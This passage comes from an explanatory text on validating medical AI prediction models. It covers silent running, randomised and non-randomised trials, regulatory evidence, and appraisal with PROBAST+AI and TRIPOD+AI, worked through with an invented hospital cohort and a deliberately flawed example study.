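or 0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016. The passage of time did not worsen the ranking at all, despite the pandemic, and the feed accounted for the whole loss. But the loss could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056.

The Brier score worsened mainly with time, which Ötles and colleagues interpret as a loss of calibration. They calculated it from each patient's highest risk score during the stay, and only 0.7% of patients became infected. Predicting 0.7% for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.007, much better than the model's in either year, so the highest risk scores were far from true risks in both years.

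Of the model's 8,070 predictors, 77% differed at least once between the live feed and the warehouse, but only 20% differed more than 1% of the time. To find out which differences mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live predictors at a time with the warehouse version. In the first half of the run, replacing the past medications group raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other replacement raised it by more than 0.005.

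Many differences arose because hospital records keep changing. Doctors cancel or alter medication orders, and the label that marks a blood result as abnormal may appear up to a day after the result. Ötles and colleagues therefore replaced medication orders with records of medications given, which change less. They also recommend storing what the database looked like at each moment, so that developers can train on the data a live model would have seen. The live system failed on 10 of 356 days.

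### A silent-running protocol for the invented cohort

Suppose the hospital admits 250 eligible patients a month. Its protocol could be as follows:

1. Freeze the model, the lactate equation, the rules for missing values and the 10% threshold, and give this version a number. Any change starts a new run.
2. Score every eligible patient when a doctor signs the admission order. Identify these patients from the live admissions list, because staff may correct the codes in the research database later.
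3. Log each input as it arrives, with its time and unit, and never overwrite it. If lactate is missing, log the reason. Log failed runs as well.
4. Hide the scores from everyone who treats the patients or judges the outcomes.
5. Continue until there are 4,500 admissions and about 225 deaths, the number that the previous section calculated for a 95% interval of width 0.3 around the calibration slope. This will take about 18 months.
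6. Take deaths before discharge from the hospital's register. Two people who have not seen the scores should settle unclear cases, such as patients who move to a hospice or another hospital. Wait until the last patient has left before the final analysis.
7. After two weeks, compare the logged inputs with a research extract for the same patients, and count the alerts. The model should flag about 12% of admissions, or one patient a day.
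8. Act on the results according to rules set in advance.

The limits in the next table are examples, which the hospital's doctors and statisticians would need to agree on before the run.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| More than 5% of patients get no score, or an input arrives in the wrong unit | Stop, repair the feed and start the count again |
| The 95% interval for the O:E ratio or the calibration slope excludes 1 | Recalibrate, then test on further patients |
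| The AUROC is below 0.70 | Return to development |
| Net benefit at the 10% threshold is no higher than that of flagging nobody | Do not show the model to staff |
| None of these | Begin supervised use |

The developers should expect to recalibrate the model. Without shrinkage, its expected calibration slope is only 0.80, with an interval of about 0.65 to 0.95 if estimated from the silent run. They could save time by shrinking the model's weights before they freeze it.

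### Early supervised use

In the next stage, a few staff see the predictions while the study team watches closely. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends checking whether alerts reach the right person, whether clinicians understand them, why clinicians override them and what happens when the system fails. Staff may ignore the alerts, or they may show automation bias, trusting the model over their own better judgement.

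The Michigan infection model reached clinical use in late 2022. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team spent months planning the rollout with doctors, nurses and pharmacists. They chose ten hospital units and simulated the number of alerts at different thresholds. At the threshold they adopted, the model would catch 31% of infections with about five alerts per unit per week. Alerts prompted staff to wash their hands with soap, which removes the bacterium better than alcohol gel does, and to stop unnecessary antibiotics. Physicians on the study team also reviewed the records of the patients at highest risk.

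A pilot is too small to show whether patients benefit. Three months of supervised use in the invented hospital would produce about 90 alerts and 15 deaths among the flagged patients. That is enough alerts to learn whether staff usually respond within an hour, but 15 deaths are far too few to tell whether the alerts reduce mortality.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial compares care with the model to care without it. Randomising individual patients gives the most information, but a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start to treat the others differently. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards or hospitals, known as clusters. Patients in one cluster tend to resemble each other, so the trial needs more of them, by a factor of

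1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial needs about three times as many patients.

MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, randomised individual women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the others.

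*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). This met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not worse.

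The evidence is too weak to support the headline claim of a 12% cut. These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 35% fewer to 19% more. The other results are stronger. epocrates reports that sensitivity was significantly higher than the control group's 73.8%, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

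TRICORDER, a trial of an AI stethoscope in UK general practice, found no such benefit. The device records heart sounds and an electrocardiogram to check for signs of heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomised 205 practices with 1.55 million registered patients. Over 12 months, practices with the device diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other practices (95% CI 0.86 to 1.02).

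That is the intention-to-treat result, which compares practices by their randomly assigned group, whether or not their doctors used the device. Doctors used it little, recording 12,725 examinations among about 702,000 patients, and use declined over time. A separate analysis compared patients examined with the device to similar patients in the control practices, and found 2.33 times as many heart failure diagnoses among the examined patients.

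The biostatistician Thomas Lumley writes in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that news reports in August 2025 covered only this second comparison. He points out that it is no longer randomised evidence, because it depends on how well the researchers matched the patients. Doctors may have chosen to examine people they already suspected of having heart problems. The device may still help when doctors use it, but giving it to practices did not lead to more diagnoses.

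Trials of models that warn of deterioration in hospital have had mixed results. CONCERN, from Columbia University, calculates risk from how often nurses check a patient and what they record, on the theory that worried nurses check and record more. In a cluster-randomised trial published in 2025, patients whose care teams saw its scores had a 35.6% lower risk of death and an 11.2% shorter stay, according to the university's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. They also had a 24.9% higher risk of unanticipated transfer to intensive care. The system would have looked harmful if the researchers had judged it by those transfers.

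Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested risk displays based on continuous heart and breathing monitors. The displays did not improve outcomes, but clinicians had moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with displays. The researchers acknowledge that sicker patients tended to move to those beds and that anyone who moved was excluded from the analysis, which partly undid the randomisation.

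### Comparisons without randomisation

Hospitals often compare outcomes before and after they introduce a model. Tang and colleagues did this for the Michigan infection model, with about 40,000 hospitalisations in each period. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the infection rate barely changed, from 5.76 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days. Use of piperacillin-tazobactam, an antibiotic linked to the infection, fell by 17% in flagged patients but did not change significantly in the rest, which makes it more plausible that the alerts caused the fall.

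A weaker design compares patients whose doctors responded to an alert with patients whose doctors did not. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), 1.06% of patients whose doctors reassessed or treated them within 24 hours of an alert had a cardiac arrest (about 15 patients), compared with 2.07% of the others (about 31). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* explains the problem with a similar sepsis study: prompt responses may be more common on well-staffed shifts, for example, and staffing itself affects outcomes. A patient may also have an arrest before the doctor has time to respond.

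When randomisation is impossible, a regression discontinuity design is often the better option. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who have nearly the same risk but get no alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to 9,938 patients at one US hospital. The intervention was associated with a 10.4 percentage point reduction in the risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Such an estimate applies only to patients near the threshold.

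### Problems that a prospective design does not solve

A prospective study avoids some faults of old records because researchers can define the outcome and log the inputs in advance, but a rare outcome is still rare. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial in four children's emergency departments, which began using a model's alerts at different, randomly chosen times. Of 200,354 visits, only 1,331 met the criteria for the analysis. Treatment was prompt in 39.0% of these with the alerts and 38.9% without. The odds ratio was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.88, so the trial could not rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

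Tang and colleagues had the same difficulty. If their alerts caught 31% of infections and the precautions prevented 30% of those, total infections would fall by only 9%. Their 95% interval ran from a 25% fall to a 20% rise. They had expected a 95% chance of detecting a benefit if the precautions were at least 30% effective, which seems optimistic.

At the 10% threshold, the invented hospital's model flags 12% of patients, including 40% of those who die. If closer monitoring prevented a fifth of the deaths among flagged patients, overall mortality would fall from 5% to 4.6%. A trial that randomised all patients would need about 90,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting this reduction.

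The hospital could instead randomise only flagged patients and show staff the alert for half of them. Mortality in this group would fall from 16.7% to 13.3%, and the trial would need about 3,600 flagged patients, or about 30,000 admissions in total. At 250 admissions a month, that would take ten years, so the hospital would have to run the trial with other hospitals or choose a more common outcome.

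Testing a model on new patients does not make up for a small development sample. A model built on 100 deaths is just as overfitted in a prospective test, although the test may reveal the overfitting. A performance estimate based on 20 future deaths is also as imprecise as one based on 20 past deaths.

Missing values persist because doctors still decide whom to test, and live data can have more gaps than old records. If lactate is missing for 30% of patients in the records, it might be missing for 45% when the model makes its prediction, because some results are not back yet. Researchers could pay for a lactate test for everyone in the study, but then they would be testing the model under conditions that won't hold after the study ends.

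### What regulators ask for

Regulators can authorise a model for sale before anyone has shown that it helps patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and this route usually does not require a trial of patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. As HealthDay (2026) reports, they could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three of the devices for clinical effectiveness.

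Published evidence is also thin for devices that analyse eye images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 36 such devices on the market in Europe, Australia and America, 7 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. Of 131 studies of the other devices, 38% were independent of the manufacturer and 22% included a sample size calculation.

A hospital that builds its own model also has obligations before staff see its scores. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, the ethics board in the US must decide at the silent stage whether the system counts as a medical device, which would bring further oversight. The board also expects checks for bias between patient groups.

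*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in England that hospital governance teams could approve as a service evaluation. The developers then used the results to prepare a safety case, which sets out a system's risks and how the hospital will control them.

### Testing again at each site

Collins and colleagues argue that a model needs validation in each population or setting where a hospital plans to use it, with periodic checks afterwards. Performance depends on local patients, treatments and data feeds, as the Michigan study showed. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also stress the value of local evaluation.

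The main objection to prospective validation is its cost, which *AI as an intervention* notes is high, especially for randomised trials. A hospital with 1,000 eligible admissions a year would also need four and a half years to complete the silent run described above, and its treatments might change in that time.

Hospitals can reduce the work of validation by repeating only the parts whose results are most likely to differ at a new site. A large trial can establish that acting on accurate predictions helps patients. Each new site can then check its data feed, its O:E ratio and whether staff respond to the alerts. Estimating the O:E ratio takes 1,825 admissions in the invented cohort instead of 4,500, and it detects a change in the overall death rate, one of the most common problems. Small hospitals can pool their results to estimate the slope. This approach is a reasonable compromise if staff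 at the new site will respond to the predictions much as staff at the trial hospitals did.

Checking too often causes false alarms. With 250 admissions and about 12 deaths a month, the O:E ratio of a perfectly calibrated model could easily range from about 0.6 to 1.7. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The hospital would do better to combine several months of data and to investigate the cause before changing the model.

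Checks become harder to interpret once staff act on the predictions. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 40 of 240 flagged patients would die without closer monitoring, and the monitoring saves 10 of them. The O:E ratio for the group falls to 0.75 and the model seems to overestimate risk, even though its predictions were correct. If the hospital then recalibrates the model, similar patients may fall below the threshold, lose the extra monitoring and die.

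To avoid this, the hospital could keep hiding alerts for a small random share of flagged patients and check calibration in that group. This is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives. The hospital would then have to record what staff did after each alert and estimate what would have happened without it, which brings back the uncertainties of an unrandomised comparison.

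## Judging a published study

A hospital considering a published model often has only the paper to judge it by. PROBAST+AI, the appraisal tool that Moons and colleagues published in March 2025, has 34 questions for finding faults in such a paper. Reviewers who used it, or the 2019 version it replaces, have usually rated most of the studies they examined at high risk of bias.

### How PROBAST+AI works

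A working group from Utrecht, Oxford and Birmingham first surveyed more than 50 researchers who had used the 2019 tool in a review of covid-19 models. It then ran three rounds of a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals anonymously and see the group's ratings before the next round. Between 95 and 144 people responded to each round, and a question generally needed support from at least 80% of them. Twenty-six people met in October 2023 to discuss the new or reworded questions. The tool therefore reflects expert opinion, and other researchers have had to test whether its ratings predict how well a model performs.

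The main change from 2019 is that assessors judge how a model was developed separately from how it was evaluated. There are 16 questions about the quality of development and 18 about the risk of bias in the reported performance. A paper that presents a new model usually needs both sets, while a paper that only tests an existing model needs the second.

Each set has four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The first three contain the same 11 questions in both sets, such as whether the predictors would be available when doctors use the model. The analysis domain has five questions for development and seven for evaluation.

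Assessors answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information, and "yes" is always the good answer. They then rate the risk of bias in each domain, and in the study as a whole, as low, high or unclear. A single "no" doesn't force a high rating, because assessors have to judge whether the fault matters. They also rate applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match their intended use. For example, a sound model of deaths in intensive care may be of little use on a general ward.

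### The questions about analysis

Assessors check whether the researchers used a large enough sample and handled missing data properly, separately for building the model and for testing it. If the researchers split the data, assessors look for evidence that no information leaked between the parts. If the study used cross-validation or bootstrapping, assessors check that the researchers repeated every step of model development in each resample.

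Two questions about class imbalance are new. The first, for model development, is whether developers who rebalanced their data then recalibrated the model or its predictions. A "yes" is only partly reassuring, because correcting the average risk can leave a calibration slope far below 1. The second, for model evaluation, is whether researchers tested the model on data they had not rebalanced.

A study can pass one of these checks and fail the other, for example if developers recalibrate the model but test it on equal numbers of deaths and survivors.

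### A worked appraisal

Suppose the developers of the invented cohort's model publish this abstract:

> We extracted the records of 2,000 past admissions, of which 100 ended in death, and excluded patients with missing values. We used SMOTE to balance the classes, then split the data at random into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%). We compared 12 machine-learning algorithms. XGBoost performed best, with an accuracy of 96%, and could help doctors identify high-risk patients at admission.

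The first three domains raise some concerns. Leaving out the 600 patients without a lactate result makes the sample unrepresentative, and the abstract gives no information on whether the lactate results were available at admission. The outcome is probably sound, because death in hospital is hard to misclassify.

The study does much worse in the analysis domain. If 91 of the 1,400 remaining patients died, SMOTE added 1,218 artificial deaths to match the 1,309 survivors. The test set then had about 524 records: 262 survivors, 18 real deaths and 244 artificial ones.

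| What assessors check | Answer | Effect of the fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | | | |
| Enough patients | No: about 73 real deaths for 20 parameters | Poor ranking, predictions too extreme | New data, or fewer predictors |
| Missing data | No | Risks probably too high for untested patients | Reanalysis |
| Recalibration after rebalancing | No information | Risks far too high if there was none | Reanalysis |
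| Steps to limit overfitting | No information | Predictions too extreme if there were none | Reanalysis |
| **Evaluation** | | | |
| More than apparent performance | Probably yes, because there was a test set | None | None |
| Enough patients | No: about 18 real deaths | Result too high or too low by chance | Resampling helps, but precision needs new data |
| Missing data | No | Could go either way | Reanalysis |
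| Test data left unbalanced | No | PPV far too high | Reanalysis |
| No leakage | No | Accuracy far too high | Reanalysis |
| All steps repeated in each resample | Not applicable to a single split | None | None |
| Suitable performance measures | No | Wrong risks go unnoticed | Reanalysis |

Leakage is the most serious fault, as it was in the preterm-birth studies. Each real death has about 13 artificial ones based on it, mostly in the training set, so information about the test patients leaks into training. In a fair test, a rebalanced model with an AUROC of 0.75 would classify only about 68% of patients correctly at the usual 50% threshold.

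The artificial records also make the result look more precise than it is. With 524 records, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 96% runs from about 94% to 98%. If the model identified 17 of the 18 real deaths, the interval for its sensitivity would run from about 73% to almost 100%.

Balancing the test set introduces a separate error by inflating the PPV. Even if the sensitivity and specificity really were 96%, the PPV would be 56% at the hospital's 5% death rate, compared with 96% in the test set.

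No separate question covers the comparison of 12 algorithms, but it counts as leakage if the developers chose the winner by its test result. Moons and colleagues advise against using the same data to select a model and to evaluate it. For example, if 12 equally good algorithms were compared on test data with 18 real deaths, and the errors in their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.8, the winner's AUROC would look about 0.05 higher than it was.

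The complete-case analysis might have the opposite effect, because leaving out untested patients often lowers the AUROC. The effect of the leak is probably much larger, though, so the two errors are unlikely to cancel out.

The study gets the worst rating for both development and evaluation. Applicability is also a high concern for a hospital that wants to score every admission, because the model was trained only on patients with a lactate result.

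The developers could fix most of these problems without collecting more data. They still have all 2,000 records, so they could impute lactate, leave the classes unbalanced, use nested cross-validation to choose among the algorithms, and report the AUROC, calibration and net benefit. They could also cut the number of predictor parameters to about 9.

Reanalysis can use at most 100 deaths, but a precise estimate of the calibration slope needs about 225. It also cannot show how the model performs in later patients or at other hospitals. If the old records do not show when each lactate result came back, the developers also need new data to find out what doctors would have known at admission.

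### How often studies fail

*Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) used the 2019 tool to assess 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 across all medical specialties. It assessed one new model per study and 19 external validations, and rated 87% of these 171 analyses at high risk of bias. The table shows the answers for the new models.

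| Check | Adequate | Inadequate | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 41% | 46% |
| Allowance for overfitting | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Performance measures, including calibration | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The standard in the first row is probably too lenient, because Andaur Navarro and colleagues required only the traditional 10 events per predictor parameter. The standard in the second may be too strict for studies that replaced missing values with a mean or median, because the reviewers prefer multiple imputation even for prediction.

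Covid-19 models did no better. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, until 2022. The final version covers 606 new prognostic models and validations of existing ones. Of these, 545 (90%) were at high risk of bias and 29 (5%) at low risk. The sample was too small in 67%, and performance was evaluated inappropriately or incompletely in 56%.

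Reviews that use PROBAST+AI also find serious faults in most studies. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* reports high concern about the development of 91 of 98 models (93%), often because the dataset was too small for such a complex model or the developers had no procedure for missing data. In *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis*, 86% of studies raised high concern about development and 90% had a high risk of bias in evaluation. All ten prediction studies in *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, which covers brain scans after head injury, had a high risk of bias.

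Intensive care models did somewhat better. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction* rated 76% of studies (25 of 33) at high risk. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a sepsis review that used both versions of the tool, rated 60% (45 of 75) at high risk. Different reviewers made these ratings, so the gap may partly reflect how strict they were.

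The new questions on imbalance are already helping reviewers find faults in published studies. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* rated all seven of the evaluations it covers at high risk of bias, and lists failure to recalibrate after rebalancing among the main reasons for the poor ratings it gave. In *Application Value of Radiomics-Based Machine Learning for Preoperative Risk Stratification*, a review of bladder cancer models, the reviewers could not tell whether 21 studies had recalibrated after rebalancing, or whether 40 had a large enough sample.

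Many papers also omit basic facts about missing data and calibration. *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models* used the original tool on 12 models that predict which people will interrupt their HIV treatment. Ten were published without a figure for how much data was missing, only three had calibration results, and none had a decision curve.

*Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023) combined ratings from 139 reviews that used the 2019 tool and found that the risk of bias had stayed about the same over time. But almost every study is rated at high risk, and assessors often disagree, so the ratings might not reveal a modest improvement.

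### Limits of the ratings

Researchers measure agreement between assessors with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, had two people rate each of 102 cardiovascular models. The pairs agreed on the overall rating 90% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33. Kappa can be low even when assessors seldom disagree, because it corrects for chance agreement. If both assessors rate 92% of models as high risk of bias, they will agree about 85% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.33.

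Assessors agree less on individual domains than on the overall rating. In the 2023 metareview, kappa for the domains was between 0.04 and 0.26, so two assessors may give quite different reasons for the same overall rating. Training seems to help. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, six people rated 20 studies using only the published guidance, then rated 22 other studies after training. Agreement on the overall rating rose by 0.41 on a scale similar to kappa, although the second group of studies may have been easier to rate. For PROBAST+AI itself, the two assessors in the surgical infection review had an overall kappa of 0.86, but agreement in individual domains was as low as 0.32.

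Assessors also depend on what the researchers chose to report. If the invented abstract had mentioned SMOTE without giving the order of the steps, the answer on leakage would have been "no information" instead of "no". A vague paper can therefore be rated less harshly than one that reports the same faults openly.

A high risk-of-bias rating also doesn't measure the size of the bias. Scaling the predictors or oversampling before splitting the data both count as leakage, but only oversampling greatly inflates the result.

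Venema and colleagues tested how well the ratings predict a loss of performance in new patients. They rated 556 cardiovascular models on six of the original tool's questions, and 95% were at high risk. They then compared each model's AUROC in development with its AUROC in external validation:

% change = (validation AUROC − development AUROC) / (development AUROC − 0.5) × 100

The median change in discrimination was −11.7% for high-risk models and −0.9% for low-risk ones, which would lower a development AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.765 and 0.797, respectively. But the high-risk models varied widely. They lost at least a third of their discrimination in a quarter of their validations, which would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.70 or less, and gained at least 2.6% in another quarter.

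This is fairly good evidence that the ratings carry some information, but the low-risk group had only 28 validations. The loss also includes the effect of testing on different kinds of patients. When the new patients closely resembled the original ones, the median change for high-risk models was −8.8%. Models with fewer faults generally lost less, so readers should look at the number and type of faults in a study as well as its overall rating.

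### What TRIPOD+AI adds

Assessors can judge a study only if its authors describe what they did. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report and includes a separate checklist for abstracts. The guideline applies to both regression and machine learning, and replaces the 2015 version.

The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* has a separate item on class imbalance, which asks authors to explain why and how they corrected for it and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. The checklist also asks for confidence intervals for performance, including in important subgroups, and an explanation of how users should handle poor-quality or missing inputs. If the invented study had followed the checklist, readers could replace most of the "no information" answers with facts.

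Authors often leave out these details. Most papers in the sepsis review gave the data source and the AUROC, but reporting was weaker on the moment of prediction, the handling of missing data, tuning and calibration. Wynants and colleagues examined 381 new covid-19 models and found that 262 (69%) came without the underlying equation. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system for comparing the completeness of model reporting across fields.

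A study can be well reported and still be unsound. Even if the invented study reported every item on the checklist, its accuracy of 96% would still be wrong. The sepsis review therefore recommends using TRIPOD+AI while planning a study. For example, developers who know they will have to report the number of real deaths in the test set may notice that 18 is too few while they can still change the design.
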